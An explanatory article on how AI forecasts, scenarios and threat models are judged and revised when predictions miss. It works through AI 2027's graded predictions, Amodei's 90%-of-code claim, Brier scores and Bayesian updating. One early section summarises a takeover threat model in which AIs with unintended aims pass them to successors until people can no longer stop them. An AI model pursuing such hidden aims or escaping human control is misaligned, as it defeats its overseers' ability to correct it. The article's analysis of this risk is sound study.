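# How AI safety threat models and forecasts are revised when predicted developments fail to occur

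## What AI forecasts and threat models predict

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Most of the systems its researchers worry about do not exist yet, so much of the field involves predicting when AI will reach some level of ability, what the AI or its users might do then, and which research or regulation would help.

Some of these predicted events happen decades late or not at all. Someone then has to decide whether the date or the reasoning behind it was wrong, or whether there was no significant error. AI researchers have faced this question since the 1960s, when the deadlines of the first ten-year predictions passed.

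### Four things people revise

A *timeline* is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. For example, in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters estimate when an AI system working on its own will settle one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open questions in mathematics), with the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the combined forecast from 17 people put the probability of this happening before 2030 at 26.5% and after January 2070 at 7.3%, with a median date of December 2035. Forecasters did not have to explain how it would happen, and they could freely change their estimates by a few points the next day.

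A *scenario* is a story whose detail makes it less likely to come true. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI coding agents speeding up AI research until machines outdo the best people at every kind of mental work around the end of 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give readers something to argue with, even when each is improbable. He recalled giving the particular goals of the AIs in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. A scenario can be improbable even if its writer chooses the most likely outcome at every step. For example, if a drastic event has an independent 3% chance of happening each month, such a writer will always leave it out, even though the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52%.

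A *threat model* is an account of how AI could cause serious harm, including who or what acts, by which steps, and under which conditions. In Lifland's threat model, roughly, a company lets its AIs do the research that produces the next generation. Those AIs have aims their developers did not intend. Staff notice warning signs, but the work continues because of a race with China, and the AIs pass their own aims on to their successors. Government and industry come to depend on the AIs. Once automated factories can keep the AIs running without human help, people can no longer stop them. All of these steps could be delayed until 2040 without changing the threat model. But if one of them turned out to be wrong, for example because developers could reliably give AIs the aims they want, the threat model would be weaker even if every capability arrived on schedule.

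A *theory of change* explains how a kind of work should reduce a risk and what assumptions that depends on. Lifland's group expected that people who disagreed with a concrete scenario would say where and write something better, while people who agreed would use it to decide what to work on. The published scenario's audience was about as large as the group's more hopeful guesses, but Lifland was disappointed at how few good rival scenarios followed. The strategy had partly failed well before anyone could say whether the forecast was right.

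### Median, mode and prior

People who quote a timeline usually quote a single year, and the year can mean two different things. The *median* is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. The *mode* is the single most likely date. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster holds these invented probabilities for some AI milestone:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
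|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7% | 7% |
| 2027 | 15% | 22% |
| 2028 | 11% | 33% |
| 2029 | 8% | 41% |
| 2030 | 6% | 47% |
| 2031 | 5% | 52% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 16% (4% a year) | 68% |
| 2036 to 2045 | 16% | 84% |
| Later, or never | 16% | 100% |

The year 2027 has the highest probability of any single year, so it is the mode. The cumulative probability first passes 50% in 2031, so the median is four years later. This forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while being 78% confident that the event will not have happened by the end of it.

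Timeline forecasts are often lopsided in this way, because an event cannot arrive in the past but can be late by any amount. In AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the group's scenario, one of Lifland's models gave a median of 2027 for an AI coder better than any human, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039.

Confusing a forecast's mode (the most likely year) with its median can make the forecast seem revised when it wasn't. When the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported at the time. By January 2026, his median for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match human experts at any mental task, was the end of 2030. Several newspapers compared the old mode with newer medians, a mistake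 that AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tries to correct. For Kokotajlo's forecast, that comparison overstates the delay by about a year.

A *prior* is the probability someone assigns before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a *posterior* is the probability they assign afterwards. In the table, the prior for arrival by the end of 2027 is 22%. A second forecaster might have put it at 95%. If arrival has not happened by then, only the second forecaster will be surprised.

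### Predictions made before 2000

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had built some of the first AI programs, wrote an address that Simon gave on 14 November 1957. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. In 1960 Simon added that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) expected that in about fifty years a computer could imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average questioner, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which was which. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines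 clever enough to design their own successors would come in 1978. By 1970 he had changed his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years.

All the deadlines passed, and most of the predicted abilities came later. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) compares the original chess forecast with IBM's Deep Blue beating the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. The forecast of an important new theorem had certainly been met by 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread. The proof ran to 17 million lines of machine-checkable code, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.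 Machines that can do any work a person can had still not appeared, and forecasters were still giving median dates for their arrival.

Turing's prediction came true about a quarter of a century late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had questioners chat for five minutes with a person and a program side by side, then choose the person. Questioners were right in only 27% of games when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted, slangy young adult. Without that persona they were right in 64%, which still meets Turing's 70% threshold. That threshold is less demanding than its reputation suggests, as questioners were right only 77% of the time against ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, found that only one participant mistook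 the machine for a human, and judged claims of a pass premature. However, it tested the older GPT-4, whose close relative GPT-4o also did badly in Jones and Bergen's games. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish that supports the GPT-4.5 result. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but judges gave 17 right answers and 16 wrong ones, with 3 undecided.

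Early AI forecasts were somewhat better than their reputation. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original texts and found that Simon's line about "any work" comes from a passage on comparative advantage, in which he expected people to keep many jobs. Another often-cited forecast comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, which quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting machines with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has enough plain errors (it calls Turing "Ronald") to make his denial credible. Not everyone in the field was optimistic, either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level machines within twenty years and 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

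### Late, absent, different or early

People call a prediction failed in at least four situations, and each calls for a different response.

The event may be late, as the chess champion was, or it may never happen. The two cases can't be told apart at the deadline, even if the event is thirty years away. In 2021, Kokotajlo forecast a rise in AI-generated propaganda. Astral Codex Ten noted that this had not happened by April 2025, which was a fair verdict on the period up to then but could not rule out a later rise.

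A predicted event can also occur in a different form from the one expected. Early AI researchers cared about chess because they thought that understanding great chess would mean understanding human thought. Some thirty years into the field, Simon's *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential* reported that grandmasters recognise something like 50,000 patterns and seldom examine more than about 100 lines of play before a move, while the strongest programs of the day knew much less about chess and compensated by searching as many as several million. The 1957 prediction eventually came true as worded, but without providing the understanding of human thought that had been the main reason for caring about it. A forecaster who records the prediction only as "late" will change the date but miss the more useful lesson that a machine can match an expert's results without having the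 expert's general abilities.

Finally, an event can come much earlier than predicted. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had AI beating people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 was early by a much wider margin. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and around 2035 in the week before it appeared. He acknowledged that many of them don't update their forecasts regularly, so their real expectation was probably somewhat sooner than 2035, though still well after 2026. The proof nevertheless came almost sixty years after 1967, the year by which Simon and Newell had predicted a new theorem.

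Developments that arrive earlier than predicted test threat models as well as timelines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports his reading and a deflationary one, that AI's skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, which would make the result a poor warning sign. Choosing between these readings takes the same kind of judgment as interpreting a missed deadline.

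The discussion below is mainly about predicted developments that arrive late or not at all. It also uses developments that arrive early to check whether forecasters are responding to the evidence. Forecasters who push their dates back after a year of little progress should also pull them forward after a year of surprising progress, and those who revise in only one direction are probably not responding to the evidence.

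### The order of revision

Before revising a forecast, forecasters have to decide whether it failed. The chess prediction appears to have failed, since no computer was world champion in November 1967. But in an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called the four predictions of 1957 "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

How much a failed prediction implies depends on the probability assigned to it beforehand. Simon and Newell gave no probabilities for their ten-year predictions, so nobody can say how surprised they should have been when those predictions failed.

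People can draw opposite conclusions about which assumption made a forecast fail. Simon later blamed the slow growth of applied AI on small memories, slow processors, and scepticism that had deprived the field of money and students. He kept his underlying theory that any system able to store, compare and rearrange symbols has what thinking requires. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued in 1965 that the field's programming methods could not reach its goal. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right.

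It makes sense to revise a forecast only after diagnosing why it failed, because the cause determines what to change. If hardware progressed too slowly, the date moves and the research programme stays, but if the methods were at fault, the strategy has to be replaced. The field made some changes of both kinds in the 1970s, when researchers turned from general problem-solvers to programs with narrow expertise and most experts stopped treating human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. In the collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three individual predictions of human-level AI were made between 1971 and 1992.

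## Deciding whether a prediction has failed

Judging a forecast takes five steps: fixing the wording, choosing a measure, waiting for the deadline, ruling on what happened and scoring the forecast. Most of the disputes described below began in the first two steps, because forecasters worded their predictions loosely and others had to find a measure afterwards.

Forecasters *operationalise* a loose prediction, such as "AI will soon do most programming", by restating it so that observers can agree whether it came true. For this example, they have to name a date, a group of programmers, a unit (lines of code, finished tasks or hours saved) and a person or organisation whose count will decide the result. Any of these choices can change the *resolution*, the ruling on whether the event happened by its deadline. People who choose only after the deadline already know which choice favours them. Threat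 models are harder to operationalise, and some critics argue that nobody can test them at all.

### How much a miss counts

Forecasters often score a yes-or-no prediction with the *Brier score*. For one event it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose two people forecast the same event and it doesn't happen. The one who gave it 20% scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and the one who gave it 90% scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

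An event's failure to occur is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance, because she expected such events not to happen four times out of five. Her Brier score is 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. If 20% of the events she gives a 20% chance do happen, her long-run average score on them is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of the event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on her forecast, and it is smallest when p equals q. If the score were the distance between p and the outcome, someone who believed 20% would do best by stating 0%.

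### Grading AI 2027

A Brier score requires a probability, and most of the dated numbers in the AI 2027 scenario came without one. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) therefore measures how fast AI was moving compared with the scenario. Its method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and at what speed, then make the rest of the forecast faster or slower to match. It calls that speed the *pace of progress*, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted.

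In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. The individual items varied a great deal:

| Item | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
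| Top US company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Revenue was among the best items and the software test among the worst, with a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress on this test, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue, guessing only about half the actual amount.

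The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, such as the one that personal-assistant agents would appear in 2025 but struggle to find regular users. It was harder to judge their prediction that chatbots in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, which a footnote limited to behaviour that users hadn't prompted. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly because users encouraged it and partly unprompted. The authors left open how far this counted against the prediction.

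The pace of progress can be used to revise the scenario's dates. The group published the scenario in April 2025 and placed the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, from 1.75 to 2.75 years after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those intervals become about 2.7 years (1.75 ÷ 0.65) and 4.2 years (2.75 ÷ 0.65), so the progression would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes a constant pace, but the group expects growth in training compute and research staff to slow. After adjusting for this, it got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

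The result also depends on how the items are averaged. The group graded fifteen numerical predictions, and seven of them were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all fifteen gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. The group instead combined the items within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. They did this because they are mainly unsure what abilities a given amount of compute will produce, and they can track abilities directly. That seems right, and it made their own scenario look slower, so they seem unlikely to have chosen the method to flatter their forecast. At 84%, January 2027 in the story becomes spring 2027, and at 58% it becomes spring 2028.

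Whether progress matches a forecast can depend on which version of the forecast is used. One example is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured coding time horizons at 80% success. They were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of a 2025 forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally graphed for that forecast, which contained an error. Progress was therefore either on schedule or a third slower than predicted.

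The other is *uplift*, the factor by which AI tools speed up AI development. The authors put its progress at only 17% of the predicted pace, the figure that looks most damaging to the scenario. If everything moved at that pace, the events predicted for January 2027 would not happen until 2035. But most of the shortfall came from a revised starting point. After publication, the authors lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, partly because a METR trial found that AI tools were slowing experienced programmers down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they first estimated a 15% speedup in April 2025 and predicted 30% by the end of the year, but later concluded that the true figures were 0% and 15%. Uplift would have risen by the predicted 15 points but only reached the forecast's starting level, so a comparison with the original curve would show no progress.

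In the real case, the forecasters' estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was close to their original estimate for the scenario's start, about eight months earlier. If uplift grows from there as fast as they predicted, it will stay about eight months behind, and the level they expected in January 2027 will arrive around September. That is a real miss, but a much smaller one than a pace of 17% would imply. Dividing by a pace only makes sense when the predicted growth rate was wrong. When uplift starts lower than predicted but grows at the predicted rate, the forecaster should add a fixed delay.

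The group graded its predictions again in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which items they included and how they combined them. At a 75% pace, they would expect the *Automated Coder* in mid-2027. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

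The list of predictions changed between August and February, so the rise from 65% can't be attributed purely to AI speeding up. The February list omits the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for the software test, which had done so badly. It also omits the compute predictions for late 2025 and, because there was too little data, the computing budget of China's largest AI company. Forecasters have good reason to retire predictions that have gone stale, but the two percentages measure different things, and it would have helped to also recalculate the August figure using the February list.

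Their worst item in August was how much the public cares about AI, which they had tied to a single survey that showed no movement. The authors felt that people were plainly talking about AI more than they had a year earlier, and wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. Some readers objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, so their impressions are less reliable than the survey. The group accepted that outsiders who know nothing else should trust the survey over the authors' impressions. It also considered a better argument, that the item never belonged in an estimate of how fast AI is improving because public attention doesn't speed up AI progress. Removing the item would raise the estimated pace. The argument is sound, but it would have carried more weight if someone had made it before the disappointing survey result.

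Some of the story's political events had not happened either. Lifland and his co-authors thought their chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had held up very well. But in the chapter on mid-2026, China's government merges the country's AI projects and commits to acquiring compute. The co-authors say they are not China experts, but they thought they would have heard if anything like that had happened. This kind of miss can't be expressed as a slower pace, because if China never centralises its AI work, the scenario is wrong on that point rather than late.

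### An old mode against a new median

Most people who heard that AI 2027 had failed heard it from sources other than a grading of its predictions. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The Irish Examiner reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, but it compared that guess, the mode of the old forecast, with a newer figure of a different kind.

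In its correction, AI Futures Project pointed out that the newer figure wasn't a median of anyone's forecast either. It came from running the group's new model once with every input set to its median value. That result can differ considerably from the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs, because the model's output doesn't change in proportion to its inputs. The website's default inputs were also those of Lifland, who expects these developments later than Kokotajlo does. Several newspapers nevertheless presented the result as Kokotajlo's view and compared it with the year he had considered most likely.

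The group took some of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first. The delay was also real. Kokotajlo himself wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

Critics think the group caused the confusion by putting a year in the title. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes a footnote on the scenario's front page, which explained that the story depicted "something like our mode" and that the authors' medians were somewhat later. Far more people saw the title than the footnote. Lifland's median at the time was 2031, and one reader called it disingenuous to set the story in 2027 anyway.

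One author replied that a scenario can fairly use the most likely year if that year isn't far out in the tails of the forecast and the writers are open about it. He added that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group began drafting in early 2024. By the time Kokotajlo changed his mind, the text was nearly finished, and moving everything back a year would have taken a lot of work. An author later said he would have preferred the title *What Superintelligence Looks Like*.

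The critics seem right about the title. A year on a cover looks like a forecast with no probability attached, and readers will judge it on 31 December regardless of the footnotes. But the forecast won't necessarily have failed if the predicted arrival hasn't happened by then. Someone who gave arrival by the end of 2027 a probability of 40% would get a Brier score of 0.16 if it didn't happen, which is better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast (lower scores are better).

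### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about jobs at a public event (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. He expected programmers to become more productive at first, because they would still decide what a program should do and how its parts should fit together.

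The forecast includes a number and a date range, June to September 2025, but Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or what counts as code. His sentence about twelve months can't fail, because "may" is compatible with almost any probability. Many people still repeated it as something he expected.

When the six months were up, The Information, a technology news outlet, asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but no other industry-wide figure was close to 90% either, so the prediction clearly failed on its broadest reading, which covers the whole industry.

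Amodei had a narrower reading in mind. In an October 2025 interview with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered that it held on many teams, but not uniformly. A month earlier he had put the figure at "70, 80, 90%".

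Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, checked the narrower reading in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He counted lines that engineers merge into a shared codebase, which is what people usually mean by the code someone has written. He estimated from public statements and private conversations with staff that AI wrote about half of those lines across the company, and 90% only on a minority of teams. If he also counted scripts that someone runs once and throws away, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. He concluded that the prediction had not come true and that Amodei should have said so.

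A year later Anthropic published a figure of its own. As it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it reported in its prospectus that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). These are the competing counts:

| What someone counted | When | AI's share | Source |
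|---|---|---|---|
| Code in production, whole industry | Autumn 2025 | 20% to 25% | The Information |
| All code, whole industry | Autumn 2025 | About 40% | The Information |
| Merged lines at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | October 2025 | Closer to 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| Contributions to Anthropic's codebase | September 2026 | Over 90% | Infobae |

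For merged code at Anthropic, the prediction failed at its deadline and came true at most a year later. Anthropic reported the share for only one month and didn't say when it first passed 90%, so the date can't be narrowed further. Greenblatt had guessed in October 2025 that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months from the original statement, or until June 2026 at the latest. The September figure is consistent with his guess but doesn't confirm it. Some individual engineers passed 90% much sooner. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, had written no code himself for more than two months.

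The prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It does report that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that engineers were increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of writing line by line. If a contribution is a line and humans wrote nearly 10% of them, each engineer was writing about 4.5 times as much code by hand as the average engineer produced in 2024, which hardly fits that description. Either Claude's share was well above 90%, or a contribution is something other than a line.

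Even a precise figure for the share of code written by AI would be weak evidence of how much faster the engineers work. AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, so its share of the lines can rise steeply while useful output rises much less. Greenblatt guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. The measure Amodei chose for his prediction is easy to count, but it turned out to be a poor guide to how close AI is to doing the whole job.

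Greenblatt also worked out how wrong the forecast was. He took "three to six months" to imply a median of about four and a half months, and so a probability of roughly 65% that it would happen within six. On his reading it didn't, which gives a Brier score of 0.65² ≈ 0.42. Greenblatt instead measured the miss in *bits*, where a forecaster gains one bit over a rival for each doubling of the probability placed on what happened. Amodei had left 35% for a later date, so a rival who had given that 80% would be ahead by log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits. Greenblatt put his own lead at a little over one. By either measure this is a moderate miss, and on its own a poor reason to ignore Amodei's other forecasts. Greenblatt was more worried that Amodei had called the prediction true when it wasn't, since Anthropic wants the public to rely on what it says about the dangers of its models.

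### Making "powerful AI by early 2027" checkable

Anthropic has made a larger prediction that is still unresolved. Its March 2025 recommendations to the White House described "powerful AI" that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to make this prediction testable.

The company's wording was inconsistent. It wrote in a blog post about the recommendations that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited an essay by Amodei. But it wrote in the submission only that they "could emerge as soon as" then, and Amodei wrote in his essay that they might come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. The first version sounds like a probability above 50%, and the others could mean 25%. Greenblatt settled on about 50% for the sake of argument.

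He then replaced the comparison with Nobel Prize winners, which nobody knows how to test, with three kinds of work that AI as capable as Amodei described ought to be able to take over:

- All or virtually all AI research and development, with progress at least as fast as human researchers would achieve.
- Virtually all the remote work in scientific research and development at any given company or laboratory, in most relevant fields.
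- The vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt asks whether AI *could* do the work, because a shortage of computers or companies' slowness to hand work over might keep it from doing all of it. If AI is still obviously unable to do any of the three by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. This test is generous to Anthropic because it stretches "early 2027" to the middle of the year and requires failure on all three. Greenblatt considers AI research the most useful of the three to watch because staff at AI companies could tell fairly easily whether it had happened. Outsiders might find out later if a company kept its best system to itself.

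When Greenblatt wrote this in autumn 2025, he gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true, compared with an assumed 50% for Anthropic. He will score only about 0.9 bits better than Anthropic if it fails, and about 3 bits worse if it comes true. He accepted that a single failed prediction made at 50% confidence shouldn't change anyone's views very much.

He therefore wanted earlier signs. Anthropic had published none, so he made up a schedule for it. He compressed the AI 2027 timeline to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027, and used it to date the intermediate stages. Research engineers, who write the code for AI experiments, would be working 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost 3 times as fast in June and about 5 times as fast in September, and AI would be doing virtually all of their work by December. His own forecast was that they would be working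 1.75 times as fast at the end of 2026. If the June stage arrived on time, he would raise his estimate from 6% to about 15%.

In June, whether the prediction had held depended on whose estimate one used. Anthropic's staff had estimated in an April survey that AI made them about 4 times as fast at coding, which would put progress ahead of schedule. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's estimate in August was 2 times, and he suspected that the staff were overestimating. Greenblatt's private estimate, which covered all AI research labour and not only coding, was 1.7 times. He had chosen a better measure than the share of code, but people can mostly estimate it only by asking engineers how much faster they feel.

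Humans were still directing the development of new models at Anthropic in November 2026, so the December stage looked unlikely to arrive on time. But Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wrote in an amended prospectus that it might imminently reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, not current ones. The threshold is relevant to whether AI can take over AI research, but crossing it would not amount to powerful AI. Anthropic also warned investors that the data it uses to judge its pace of development arrive late, so it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it had happened.

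## What follows when a predicted date passes without the event

Once everyone agrees that an event did not happen by its predicted date, probability theory requires a forecaster at least to rule out the dates that have passed and scale up the remaining probabilities until they total 100%. The forecaster in the earlier table of invented probabilities gave an AI milestone a 22% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, 78% of her original probability remains, so she divides the probability of each later outcome by 0.78. Her 11% for 2028 becomes 14%, and her 16% for "later, or never" becomes 21%. Her median moves three years, from 2031 to 2034, after two years of waiting.

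She applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Here the hypotheses are arrival dates, and the evidence is that nothing has arrived yet. That evidence is impossible if the arrival date has passed and certain if it is in the future, so she multiplies the probabilities of past dates by 0 and those of future dates by 1.

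Statisticians write S(t) for the probability that the event has not happened by time t. If it has not happened by an earlier time s, the chance that it still won't have happened by t is

S(t) ÷ S(s)

Doctors use this formula for patients who have already lived through the most dangerous period, as *Conditional Survival* (2026) explains. If 60% of patients live at least two years and 30% live at least five, a patient who has lived two years has a 50% chance of living to five.

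### How far the median moves

A forecaster who is sure that an event will happen within ten years, but has no idea when, gives each year a 10% probability. Her median date is five years after the forecast. If three years pass without the event, seven equally likely years remain, and her median moves to 6.5 years after the forecast. The median date is now 1.5 years later, but the remaining wait until it has fallen from 5 years to 3.5.

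The result is different if the *hazard rate*, the chance that the event happens in the next period given that it hasn't happened yet, is constant. At 5% a year, the chance of getting through t years without the event is 0.95^t, which falls to one half after about 13.5 years. Three years without the event don't change the chance for the fourth, so the median wait is still about 13.5 years and the median date is exactly three years later than before.

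The ten-year forecaster's median moves less because her hazard rate rises, from 10% in the first year to 14% in the fourth and 100% in the tenth. The median moves by less than the time that has passed when the hazard rate rises, and by more when it falls.

Events that need a series of preliminary steps usually have a hazard that rises over time. A 2022 forum post, *updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, gives the example of India's nuclear arsenal. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that India had 160 warheads, and it can't have 200 before it has 161. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that India will reach 200 within a year. If six months pass without it, the chance of India reaching 200 by the original deadline would fall to 2.5% with a constant hazard, but only to 4.4% with one of the steeply rising hazards in the post. An AI capability that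 depends on several earlier advances would follow the same pattern, so a few early years without it would be only weak evidence about whether it will arrive.

### Two models and three quiet years

Forecasters of AI don't know the hazard rate. One who is torn between two accounts of AI progress might put half her weight on a fast model, with a 30% chance of arrival each year, and half on a slow model, with 5%. The chance of three quiet years is 0.7³ = 34.3% under the fast model and 0.95³ = 85.7% under the slow one. Since she started with equal weights, the fast model's new weight is

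0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.857) ≈ 29%

Her median was originally about year 4.5, when 0.5 × 0.7^t + 0.5 × 0.95^t falls to one half. After the three quiet years it is about year 10.7. Waiting accounts for three of the 6.2 years by which it moved, and the rest comes from her growing belief that the slow model is right. If the quiet continues, her forecasts look like this:

| Quiet years so far | Weight on the fast model | Median date | Remaining wait |
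|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Year 4.5 | 4.5 years |
| 3 | 29% | Year 10.7 | 7.7 years |
| 6 | 14% | Year 16.7 | 10.7 years |
| 10 | 5% | Year 22.6 | 12.6 years |

She has used the same method throughout, and could have calculated the whole table on the first day. Her forecasts still look terrible to an outsider, because she first expected the event in four or five years and, ten years later, expects it in nearly thirteen.

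Her forecast also becomes less precise. At the start, the middle half of her distribution runs from year 1.5 to year 13.8. After three years without the event, it runs from year 5.4 to year 23.5. At the start of 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty in its forecast for automated coding. One of its forecasters replied that it should reduce it on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if timelines came to look longer. The probability would then spread over more years, in which computing power and research staff would be growing more slowly.

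### Rational and biased postponement

A receding date is weak evidence of bias, and the number of medians that have passed without the event is better evidence. A well-calibrated forecaster who sets a new median whenever the old one expires has a 50% chance of seeing the first one pass without the event, a 25% chance of seeing the first two pass, 12.5% for three and about 6% for four. A forecaster who moves a median from 2031 to 2034 in 2027 has not yet missed a date, because 2031 is still ahead. A hundred forecasters' missed medians for one AI milestone are not a hundred independent errors, because they all depend on the same event.

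Repeatedly postponing a predicted event is a sign of bias if the forecaster gave a high probability to each short window that passed without it. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the event will occur within five years, it doesn't, and the same thing happens with two more five-year forecasts. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of three misses in a row was 0.2³, or 0.8%. Another forecaster who gave 20% each time would have had a 51% chance of the same outcome, so three postponements would not be a sign of bias in that case.

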